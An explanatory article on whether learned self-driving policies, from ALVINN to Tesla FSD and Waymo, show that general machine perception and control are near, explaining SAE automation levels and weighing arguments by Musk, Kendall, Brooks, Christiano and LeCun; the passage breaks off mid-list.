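# Does learned driving show that general perception and control are nearly solved? Driver assistance, full autonomy and the evidence

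## What a learned driving policy is, and what people infer from it

Neural networks trained largely on recordings of human drivers now steer, brake and accelerate cars through ordinary city traffic. Some researchers and companies infer that machines able to see and act in the physical world generally must be close. That inference depends on the networks having learned a general skill at reading unfamiliar scenes and acting well in them, which more data of the same kind would extend to kitchens, warehouses and hospital wards. It would be a bad inference if their success rested on conditions peculiar to driving, such as a huge number of recorded human examples, standardized roads, very few controls, and a person at the wheel to catch mistakes.

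Companies that build driving systems are among those who draw this inference. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* web page presents the company's approach as the only way to reach "a general solution for full self-driving, bi-pedal robotics and beyond". In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the driving-software company Wayve, talks of moving toward general-purpose intelligence. Judging such a broad claim requires some terms, and a single street scene can illustrate most of them.

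### A car and a double-parked van

A car is driving along a street with one lane in each direction. Ahead, a delivery van with its hazard lights flashing is double-parked in the car's lane. The car must either cross the centre line into the oncoming lane or wait behind the van until the delivery is finished.

Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene. From camera pixels, for example, it might identify a stationary van thirty metres away, with someone's feet visible beneath the open rear door. Control, in the narrow engineering sense, turns an intended path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Between the two are prediction, which estimates whether the van will pull away or the person will step out, and planning, which decides whether to wait or go around and what path to take. People who say that general perception and control are nearly solved usually mean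 the whole chain, including prediction and planning, which account for most of the difficulty in the van example.

A policy is a rule for getting from what a machine senses to what it does next. A programmer can write one by hand. A learned policy is a function that a training procedure has fitted to data, usually a neural network:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the sensor readings at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers, which training changes. The policy that Kieto (2026) trained in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, a simulator study, acts twenty times a second, so a ten-second pass around the van takes two hundred actions.

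Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, fits the policy to recordings of an expert, here a human driver. Each recorded moment pairs what the sensors picked up with the action $a^*_t$ that the person took, and training looks for the numbers that make the average mismatch $\ell$ as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a^*_t\big)$$

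Given enough recordings of people encountering parked vans, the network learns to slow down and edge out when its input image resembles those recordings, without anyone having to define a van. However, training scores the policy on situations that the human driver got into, while on the road the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. This problem has been present throughout the method's history, and Kieto makes it central to the simulator study.

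A policy trained to imitate people also copies their habits. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated an early version of the company's imitation-trained system, the car rolled through a stop sign. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop. Musk said regulators insisted that Tesla specially train the system to obey stop signs, InsideEVs reported. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) makes the general point that an imitator can do no better than the expert it copies.

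Reinforcement learning does not need an expert to imitate. The policy tries actions and receives a score for their outcomes, and training raises its expected total score. In the van example, this would mean thousands of simulated attempts, with points for getting down the street and a heavy penalty for touching anything. The policy could discover a manoeuvre that nobody had demonstrated, such as creeping out to see past the van before committing to pass. It could also learn to pass within a hand's breadth of a cyclist if the designers forgot to penalise that. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, adds that reinforcement learning needs no human driving data but uses its own experience inefficiently, so some researchers train a policy by imitation first and then refine it by trial.

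How engineers structure a system is separate from how they train it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) divides the field into modular and end-to-end approaches. A modular system is a pipeline of separately built parts. One part detects the van, another tracks it and confirms that it is not moving, another predicts that it will stay there, a planner applies rules about when a car may cross the centre line, and a controller follows the resulting path. If the car makes a mistake, engineers can look at what each part passed on and find the fault. The weakness is in what the parts pass to each other. As Kapse points out, a detector typically passes on only a box and a label, so the planner gets no information about the flashing lights, the open door or the feet. Early errors also affect later parts. If the detector mistakes the van for the end of a traffic queue, the car will wait behind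 it.

An end-to-end system is one trained network from sensor input to driving output. During training, an error in the final steering command adjusts every layer, including those that process the image, so the network can keep whatever visual details turn out to matter for driving. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy describes a car deciding whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, a judgement that programmers find hard to write as rules. The drawback is that it is hard to tell why the network did what it did. Some designs reduce this problem by also training the network on side tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating depth. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) credits these tasks with making end-to-end methods easier to interpret and more robust.

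People who infer general ability from driving often conflate these categories. A modular system can contain learned parts, and most do. An end-to-end network can be trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. A car that drives well is therefore evidence about one particular combination of design, training and data, and crediting any one of these alone requires further argument.

Driving through a city is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can list its situations in advance, so success requires handling cases that the designers did not foresee. The van might be a removal lorry with its ramp down. Its driver might mistakenly wave the car through. It might start to reverse, be on fire, or have a police officer beside it directing traffic by hand. Each of these situations is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car often meets one, which is what engineers mean by the long tail.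 Suppose there were ten thousand kinds of odd situation, and a car met each kind once in a million miles. It would meet an odd situation every hundred miles on average, but a million miles of recordings would hold only about one example of each kind. Kapse considers it nearly impossible to cover every driving scenario during training. Much of the inference therefore depends on how a network handles a van situation for which it has no example.

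### From ALVINN to 2024

Carnegie Mellon University began building its Navlab vehicles in 1984, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. By the end of the decade it had a Chevrolet van carrying computers, a video camera and a laser range finder. Most of the university's driving software found the road with hand-written image processing, but Dean Pomerleau tried a small neural network. His network, *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser image of 8 by 32, and one number for whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. Its output was one of 45 steering curvatures, from sharp left to sharp right.

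Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct curvature, rather than by having it imitate a driver. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A hand-written program from the same university drove the course about as accurately at twice the speed, on a faster computer. Pomerleau stressed that half an hour of training had matched many months of hand-tuning. The network failed at forks in the road, where it could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and swing between them. The double-parked van poses a similar problem, since waiting and passing can both be right but a compromise between them would cause a collision.

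The next version learned by imitation. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to match the person's steering. The network now took only the camera image as input and chose one of 30 steering directions. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the driving included no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted each image sideways in software, making fourteen extra views in which the van appeared off-centre, each with a corrected steering direction. After this training the van drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on stretches of up to half a mile.

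It managed this on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, but with a separately trained network for each kind of road. Pomerleau was still working on ways to combine them. The training method was general, but each network it produced handled only one kind of road. People today can miss the same distinction when they cite the range of tasks a method can be trained for as evidence of the range a single machine can handle.

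*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger-scale version of the idea, a steering network built at the chip company NVIDIA. The network took in the image from one front-facing camera and output one number, the inverse of the turning radius, thirty times a second. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving, in several states and all sorts of weather, and kept only the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane. Like Pomerleau, they added shifted and rotated views, with steering labels that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The network's early layers came to respond to road edges, although nobody had labelled them.

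On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98% of the time, and it covered ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention. The 98% leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each intervention counts as six seconds, as it did in Bojarski and colleagues' simulator, 98% means one intervention every five minutes. In 1995 another Carnegie Mellon car had already steered itself for 98.2% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the throttle and brakes. The NVIDIA network would have had no good response to the double-parked van, because it did not control the brakes and its training data contained no lane changes.

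Tesla made its switch in early 2024, with version 12 of the software sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). Until then, programmers had written much of the code that decided what the car did. The release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. By Elluswamy's later account, the network takes in several camera views, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, and outputs the driving controls. The output had grown from steering alone to all of driving, and the data from Pomerleau's five minutes to the most useful samples from a fleet that, Elluswamy says, generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

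Tesla's *Q1 2024 Update* (2024), a report to shareholders, lists changing lanes, choosing forks, making turns and steering around vehicles and objects among the abilities of its learned driving software. The company also wrote that the architecture had clearly proved to be the right solution for autonomy at scale. In a footnote to the product's name, however, it said that a driver must actively supervise the software and that it does not make the car autonomous. Musk told investors in April 2024 that the software had gone out to around 1.8 million vehicles in North America and that about half of the people who had it were using it, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). Those figures show wide use under supervision, but not how often drivers had to step in.

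As of December 2026, supervised systems drive many private cars. Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter, though that figure includes people who bought the software outright years ago (Lambert 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). Driverless taxis serve a limited set of cities. Alphabet's Waymo was open to riders in 14 by September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla's smaller service covers parts of six US metropolitan areas, and in one of them the cars still carry safety drivers (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Nobody sells or operates a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, which is Level 5, the highest level on the automation scale of the engineering body SAE International.

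## The SAE levels and what separates driver assistance from full automation

SAE International's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and most arguments about how close cars are to driving themselves use its terms. SAE defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE first issued the document in 2014. The current edition, from April 2021, drew a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who support a car from a distance, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). SAE shares the text with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. On its project page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards institute DIN lists August 2023 as the start of work on a successor.

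### Four terms and six levels

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. It covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. The driver behind the double-parked van is performing this task when they notice the feet below the open door and decide whether to pull out. The task excludes deciding whether to make the trip, where to go and when to leave.

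A system counts as driving automation only if it continuously performs part of the driving task and responds to events as they happen. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify because it holds its speed regardless of what the car in front does. A car with both can therefore still be Level 0.

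The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", SAE's term for a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. SAE treats the fallback as a separate ability from driving. A system might drive through traffic jams without error and still be unable to leave the road when one of its radar sensors fails.

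The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the feature to work. It can include road types, speeds, weather, time of day, a mapped area, or visible lane markings. In one of SAE's examples, a truck carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre thirty miles away, by day and only on prescribed roads.

The last term is the person's role. A driver does at least part of the driving task and supervises any driver-assistance feature that is running. A passenger has no part in the driving. SAE places the "fallback-ready user" between the two. This person need not watch the road but must be fit to drive and able to notice a request to take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can react to promptly without having watched it.

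A system's level depends on which jobs it does. If it handles either steering or speed, but not both at once, it is at Level 1. If it handles both, it is at least at Level 2. If it also does all the watching and responding, it is at least at Level 3, and if it provides its own fallback, at least at Level 4. If it does all this with no limit on its design domain, it is at Level 5.

| Level and SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who provides the fallback | Where it works | Person in the driver's seat |
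|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited domain | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited domain | Fallback-ready user |
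| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited domain | Passenger |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

SAE calls only Level 1 "Driver Assistance" and groups Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support". In ordinary usage, driver assistance covers both levels because both require a human to supervise at all times.

### How to read a level

An SAE level describes a driving feature, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE's example is a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, all of which share much of the same hardware and software. At any moment, the car operates at the level of the feature the driver has switched on.

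The manufacturer assigns the level according to who it intends to do each part of the driving. According to SAE International, no set of outside tests could establish the level. A prototype taxi intended to run without a driver is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback-ready user, despite performing the role badly. A Level 5 system that meets a road it cannot handle does not become Level 4 for that reason alone.

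A system's SAE level is poor evidence of its skill because the level depends on what its designers intend. A system that drove a million miles without needing a correction would still be Level 2 if its maker told drivers to supervise it, and a prototype that drives very badly is Level 4 if its designers mean it to be. An argument from a car's driving to a general ability needs evidence of how well the system drives and on which roads.

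Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the person to the system. A Level 2 system may detect a lot, but SAE assumes that it cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to catch those. If Level 2 software misses the feet behind the van, the driver must see them and brake. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, so the software must either handle the situation or detect in time that it cannot and request a takeover. After the request, it must keep driving for at least several seconds while the person looks up and takes the wheel.

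That handover is the weak point of Level 3, because a distracted person has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, in a situation the software could not manage. A car may have a backup plan if the person does not respond, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE does not count this as fallback, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is clearly less safe than one on the shoulder.

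A hands-free feature is still Level 2 if the driver must stay attentive. *Autonomous Driving*, a report by the German technology news site heise, describes two BMW features that illustrate the difference between Levels 2 and 3. Autobahn Assistant, a Level 2 feature, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must stay attentive. Personal Pilot, a Level 3 feature, let drivers turn to other activities, but it had a lower top speed of 60 km/h and worked only on motorways with physically separated lanes.

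Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also requires different hardware. Mercedes-Benz told the trade publication WardsAuto that turning its newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly mean adding redundant steering, braking and power. A driver who is watching the road can cope when the power steering fails, but one absorbed in a film cannot, so the car needs backup systems. Further training of a learned policy cannot provide them.

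Legal responsibility tends to shift at the same point. According to the market analysts S&P Global (2026), the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward, a main reason carmakers prefer to stop just short of it. But the SAE levels define technical roles, so a company can accept liability without changing a system's level. In May 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD gave a one-year safety guarantee for the city-driving functions of two of its assistance systems. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), its chairman, Wang Chuanfu, described this as taking on the responsibilities of Levels 3 and 4 while still at Level 2. The systems remain Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

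Levels 4 and 5 divide the jobs between human and system in the same way and differ only in the design domain, which can be very small at Level 4. Airport shuttles, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep everything else out of their way. SAE points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build than such a shuttle. A Level 4 system can therefore work very well within its domain and still be far from Level 5.

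The size of a domain also doesn't show where else the software could drive. SAE says in a footnote that a company may limit the domain for business reasons unrelated to technical ability, such as revenue or caution about risk. A taxi that serves one city might be able to drive in fifty others or in none, and someone has to test it there to find out.

### What Level 5 requires

At Level 5 the system does the whole driving task, provides the fallback, and is not restricted by design to particular places, weather or times of day. It must be able to operate on the road "anywhere within its region of the world" and in all road conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional car.

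The comparison with a human driver also limits what Level 5 requires. In a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, where a person could not reasonably drive either, a Level 5 car may pull over and wait for conditions to change. It need not drive off-road, but the road network includes car parks and private campuses open to the public. SAE International would still classify a car as Level 5 if it could drive on every road in the United States but stopped at the Canadian border for legal or commercial reasons. The car would not qualify if it stopped there because its software could not read Canadian road signs.

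J3016 is a classification and sets no crash rate or other standard of performance, so a system could in principle be Level 5 by design and drive badly. People who ask when Level 5 will arrive usually mean a car that can go everywhere and drive at least as safely as a person, which is stricter than SAE's definition. Forecasts that leave out the safety condition are easier to fulfil.

Level 5 is a demanding standard because designers can't deal with rare, difficult situations in the usual way, by excluding them. If snow-covered lane markings confuse a Level 4 taxi, its operator can keep it in the depot on snowy days. The maker of a Level 5 car has to solve the problem, since ordinary people drive in snow. The same goes for unpaved lanes, roadworks with a man waving a flag, and every other difficulty that a typical driver gets through. Success across all driveable roads would therefore be much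 stronger evidence of an ability to deal with the unforeseen, and so of general perception and control, than success within limits the company chose, though the evidence would still come only from roads.

SAE also has a practical reason for objecting when people call a Level 4 vehicle that operates only in a city centre "fully automated". For someone who cannot drive, such as a blind person, only a Level 5 car could make all the trips that other people drive themselves.

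### Classifying the cars of 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system because it controls both steering and speed but relies on the driver to supervise it and complete the task of monitoring the road. The range of driving it can handle does not change its level.

I would call Tesla's current system Level 2, because SAE leaves it to the manufacturer to define a feature's proper use, and Tesla's instructions for the feature it currently sells require supervision. A critic could cite SAE's rule about prototypes and describe it instead as a Level 4 system that customers are testing, since Tesla intends to release an unsupervised version. The label therefore depends heavily on a company's account of its own product.

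Almost no cars on sale offer Level 3. Mercedes-Benz introduced its traffic-jam feature, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot, which cost an extra 6,000 euros. Early in 2026, heise listed these two as the only Level 3 features on the German market and reported that both companies were leaving them out of their revised flagship models. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked at up to 40 mph in California and Nevada and was the only Level 3 product available to American drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Stellantis had shelved its own version in 2025. In November 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW still cited weak demand but was continuing development.

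Because Level 3 makes the system responsible for watching the road, carmakers limited the feature to conditions they could vouch for, namely slow motorway traffic in good weather. S&P Global describes the result as technically working but commercially unsustainable, because the sensors were expensive, the feature deactivated often and it was of little use to buyers. Accounts of Mercedes's next step conflict. The company told WardsAuto that it was working on both a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and a Level 4 system. In November 2026, however, the Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), carried a report that Mercedes's technology chief planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

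In China, by contrast, Level 3 is expanding, though mostly through trials. The government approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A fleet of one of these models, an Arcfox sedan, had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026 on designated routes such as a Beijing airport expressway, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Volkswagen has begun road tests in Hefei and aims to have its technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

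Waymo's service is Level 4. It almost exactly matches one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle that an operator sends out to carry ride-hailing customers within a geo-fenced area. The classification depends on what the company's remote staff do. At this level, they may respond to a car's request for advice, for instance by confirming that the object in its lane is an empty bag, or suggest a path around roadworks, as long as the car does the driving. They may also drive a car away by remote control after it has parked itself. If the system relied on them to take over the driving whenever it failed, SAE would class it as Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

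Tesla's driverless taxis are also Level 4, since they work only in particular areas. In the one metropolitan area where safety drivers are still aboard, the service is Level 4 under the rule about prototypes, provided that Tesla intends it to run without them. The unsupervised version Tesla plans for its customers would also be Level 4 if it works only inside the taxi zones. A company could run much the same neural network in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 taxi. The two vehicles would differ in who watches the road, what happens after a failure, and where the car may go.

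### Objections to the scale, and alternatives

Critics often complain that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like a ladder, with a Level 2 car two-fifths of the way to full automation. SAE replies that the numbers are only names and imply no ranking by merit or sophistication and no order of deployment. Recent history supports this reply, because driverless taxis reached the streets without private cars first passing through Level 3. But J3016 itself refers to "higher levels of driving automation". It also explains how SAE adapted an earlier German scale, which had no Level 5, and there it praises distinctions that allow a "step-wise progression through the levels". Readers who see a ladder have therefore not simply misread the document. Whether supervised systems actually develop into driverless ones is a separate question that only road records can answer.

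A more serious defect is that the scale combines who does which driving job and where the feature works into one number. SAE International acknowledges that the two are independent and recommends stating the level and the design domain together, as in "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres". That works well in engineering documents, but advertisements and headlines tend to keep the number and drop the domain, so an airport shuttle sounds as advanced as a city taxi.

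Carmakers sell advanced Level 2 systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", and Chinese companies have advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9". SAE rules out fractional levels because they obscure the division of roles, in which a driver either has to watch the road or does not. The companies do have a point that buyers need more detail, since "Level 2" covers both a car that keeps its lane on a motorway and one that drives across a city. But those cars differ in design domain and ability, while a label of 2.9 suggests that the driver is nearly free to stop watching, which is a dangerous thing to believe.

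Chinese regulators are preserving the legal distinction between systems that a driver must supervise and systems that a driver need not, which marketing has blurred. By August 2026 about 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions. From January 2027 a mandatory standard for new models will sort these systems into single-lane, multi-lane and navigation types and hold the driver responsible in every case, Gasgoo reports. A separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

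Others would replace the numbers. In 2023 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, proposed four categories: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. These specify what people must do, though not where the feature works, and they separate the two kinds of Level 2 feature that the plus signs are meant to distinguish. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, would ask only whether the car needs a human driver. That test puts Levels 2 and 3 on one side and Levels 4 and 5 on the other, and it is hard to blur in an advertisement. For judging how general a machine's abilities are, though, it omits the more useful half of SAE's description, the conditions in which the system can drive, so a shuttle on a fenced track passes as easily as a taxi in city traffic.

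## The argument from driving to general ability, and the argument in reverse

Cars that use learned driving lead some people to expect machines to have general physical ability soon. Others look at the same cars and reason that general machine intelligence must be far away, because machines still cannot drive everywhere a person can. The two arguments rely on different claims about how driving relates to other abilities.

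### From the car to the robot

Musk made the first argument to investors in 2023, while showing a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, walking slowly and carrying a detached robot arm to a workstation. According to New Atlas, he said that nobody was close to Tesla on "real-world AI". Referring to "the same AI that drives the car", he described the car as a robot on wheels and Optimus as a robot on legs. He said that a humanoid isn't much help if somebody has to program its every action, and that it should be able to learn a job from a demonstration or a simple instruction.

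Kendall makes a more careful version of the argument in the Sequoia Capital interview. He thinks Wayve's driving system is turning into a general-purpose navigation agent, which takes any sensor view and a goal and produces a safe path. He expects that ability to spread first to trucks and other machines that move around, and later to manipulation, meaning work with hands or grippers. He puts manipulation at about the stage self-driving had reached in 2015, because data are scarce, the hardware supply chain is immature and touch sensing is still very hard. But he expects a large model trained on several kinds of machine to become more general with each one.

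As a series of steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Policies learned from data now drive well in ordinary traffic.
2. Driving well in ordinary traffic takes most of the abilities that other physical tasks take.
3. A machine that performs a task well has the abilities that the task takes.
4. So learned policies already have most of the abilities that other physical tasks take, and machines that can do those tasks are near.

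The conclusion depends on premise 2, which neither Musk nor Kendall states in these passages. Musk came close to stating it in July 2021, when he wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" (Elfer 2021, *Elon Musk says he didn’t expect creating self-driving cars*). He has also given a reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, which is that the road system "is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes.

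These remarks are about cars that drive themselves without supervision, not about what supervised driving requires. If Musk is right, Tesla will have solved a large part of real-world AI once its cars no longer need the driver. Until then, premise 1 describes supervised driving, while the plausible reading of premise 2 describes unsupervised driving, and the argument treats the two as the same.

The reason Musk gives also counts against his conclusion. Engineers paint lanes, standardise signs and keep most pedestrians on pavements so that drivers can read a road at speed, but kitchens are not standardised in this way. Fortune (2022) made this objection when Tesla was preparing to show its robot, and called a useful household robot in some ways a harder problem than self-driving. Furniture and floor surfaces differ from flat to flat, cats and toddlers get underfoot, and the robot would have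 to learn many different jobs, whereas a car only has to drive.

Driving also requires only simple outputs. A reader of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog quoted an earlier post in which Kendall called driving the ideal place to start with robot learning, because the basic choice is left, right, straight or stop, and the task needs no long-term memory or strategy. The reader also quoted Jeff Schneider, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon who had worked on Uber's self-driving cars, as saying that a driver only has to look a few seconds ahead and gets constant feedback. Kendall thought the hard part was interpreting what the cameras see, and Schneider thought it was the rare events.

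Premise 2 is therefore much more believable for perception than for control. A network that can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian and predict which way they will step has learned something a delivery robot could use, but a machine can't learn how hard to grip an egg from steering and braking. Kendall's claim about navigation holds up fairly well against this objection. Musk's does not, because it covers a robot with hands.

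### The same cars as evidence of delay

In 2019 Brooks used driving to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level abilities, was much further away than many of his colleagues believed. His argument, from Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, has this form:

1. A machine with general human-level intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Driving does not take general human-level intelligence, so it is a lower bound, and Brooks believes "a very low bound".
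3. Cars that drive themselves on any road are 30 to 50 years away.
4. So general human-level intelligence is at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably much more.

The third premise came from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before founding Aurora. Brooks chose him because he was an enthusiast with good reason to give an early date. Brooks was arguing against people who expected general intelligence soon. He cited a 2018 conference survey in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected it by 2029.

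Brooks also called the experts in a book by Martin Ford, whose average date was 2099, wildly optimistic on average. A lower bound of 2049 to 2069 rules out Kurzweil's date but is compatible with 2099, so against these experts Brooks needs the extra judgement that driving is a *very* low bound. He had given Ford the year 2200 himself, and later preferred 2300, which he chose to show how pointless such predictions are.

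Musk's premise was that anything that can drive must have much of general ability. Brooks's premise is the converse, that anything with general ability must be able to drive, so a person can accept one and reject the other. Someone who accepted both in full would have to expect driving and general ability to arrive together. One of Brooks's readers thought full autonomy would require almost complete AGI, and Brooks replied that he was not so sure, but might be too optimistic.

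The first premise is close to true by definition. When another reader suggested that driving might be a reflex skill an AGI could lack, Brooks replied that a machine unable to do what people can learn to do is not as general as people. But a general intelligence could run in a data centre and be physically far too large for a car. A commenter on another essay estimated that Tesla's driving chip drew 36 watts, which reduced the car's range by about two-thirds of one per cent. Ten times the computing would reduce the range by about 6% and require thousands of dollars' worth of chips, and a hundred times would severely impair the car. These are rough estimates, but they show how the most capable AI could exist for some years before anyone could fit it in a car.

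Premise 3 is the weakest. Urmson told The Verge (*How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, 2019) to expect small deployments within five years and then a phasing-in over 30 to 50 years, which sounds like a forecast about adoption. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* (2019) reports that he gave the same span for cars being "everywhere". A reader put such quotations to Brooks, who answered that the early deployments would be confined to limited areas and that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was decades off. Brooks is right that a few taxis in one city would not be Level 5. But a technology can be ready long before it is everywhere, and the lower-bound argument needs the date when machines become *able* to drive, not the date when they have replaced most human drivers.

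Deployment can lag ability for several reasons. Sensors may cost too much for a private car, and a manufacturer may not want to accept liability for every crash. Even a car that is already as safe as a human driver has to drive an enormous distance before anyone can demonstrate its safety. Brooks thinks the cause is limited ability. He told a Tesla enthusiast that average performance is impressive but does not include the edge cases, "and that is what is delaying deployment". Both kinds of explanation are probably partly true, and the argument from slow deployment to limited ability holds only to the extent that Brooks is right.

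Using Urmson's forecast this way is also somewhat circular. Anyone who forecasts that self-driving cars are decades away is presumably assuming that nobody will build a general intelligence in the meantime, since such a machine could solve driving too. Kurzweil expected a general intelligence by 2029, so he had no reason to accept the forecast. Brooks can still reply that Urmson knew the field and had met real difficulties, but that makes the argument an appeal to experience and much less like a proof.

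Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the second premise. In 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) still denied that driving is an easy problem that machines should solve well before they can do work such as software engineering. He argued that evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as an engineer's or scientist's work, or harder. Driving also depends unusually heavily on avoiding mistakes in rare, dangerous moments, whereas programmers can test their code before anyone relies on it.

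Events since then have favoured Christiano on this point. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, but no car has reached Level 5. This shows that much of what people feared or hoped for from general AI can arrive before a Level 5 car does. It doesn't refute Brooks's definition, because a system that can prove theorems but cannot drive is still not general in his sense. Christiano changed his views only slightly. He concluded that he should have given the ten cities 30 to 40% instead of 60%, and that he should trust sceptics somewhat more. He still gave about a 30% chance that AI able to substitute cheaply for human experts would arrive by July 2033.

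Applied to general perception and control, Brooks's argument is simpler and needs no dates. A machine with a person's general physical ability could learn to drive on the roads people use, so if nobody can build a car that does this, no machine has that ability yet. The remaining difficulty is telling whether developers are unable to build such a car, have not been allowed to, or cannot afford to. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) names the human intervention rate as the key measure of whether self-driving will succeed. For judging general ability, this rate is more useful than the number of cars on the road because it measures how often the machine needs help.

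### Twenty hours of practice

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, draws a different lesson from driving. Brooks was arguing about dates, while LeCun is arguing about how machines learn. He was already making the case in 2022, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), and he repeated it at Brown University in April 2026. On the slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, says that 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and asks where his Level 5 car and his domestic robot are. The steps are roughly these:

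1. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.
2. Companies have millions of hours of recorded driving, and no policy trained to imitate it drives as reliably as a person.
3. Intelligence is the ability to take on new tasks with little or no training.
4. So current learning methods lack something essential to intelligence.

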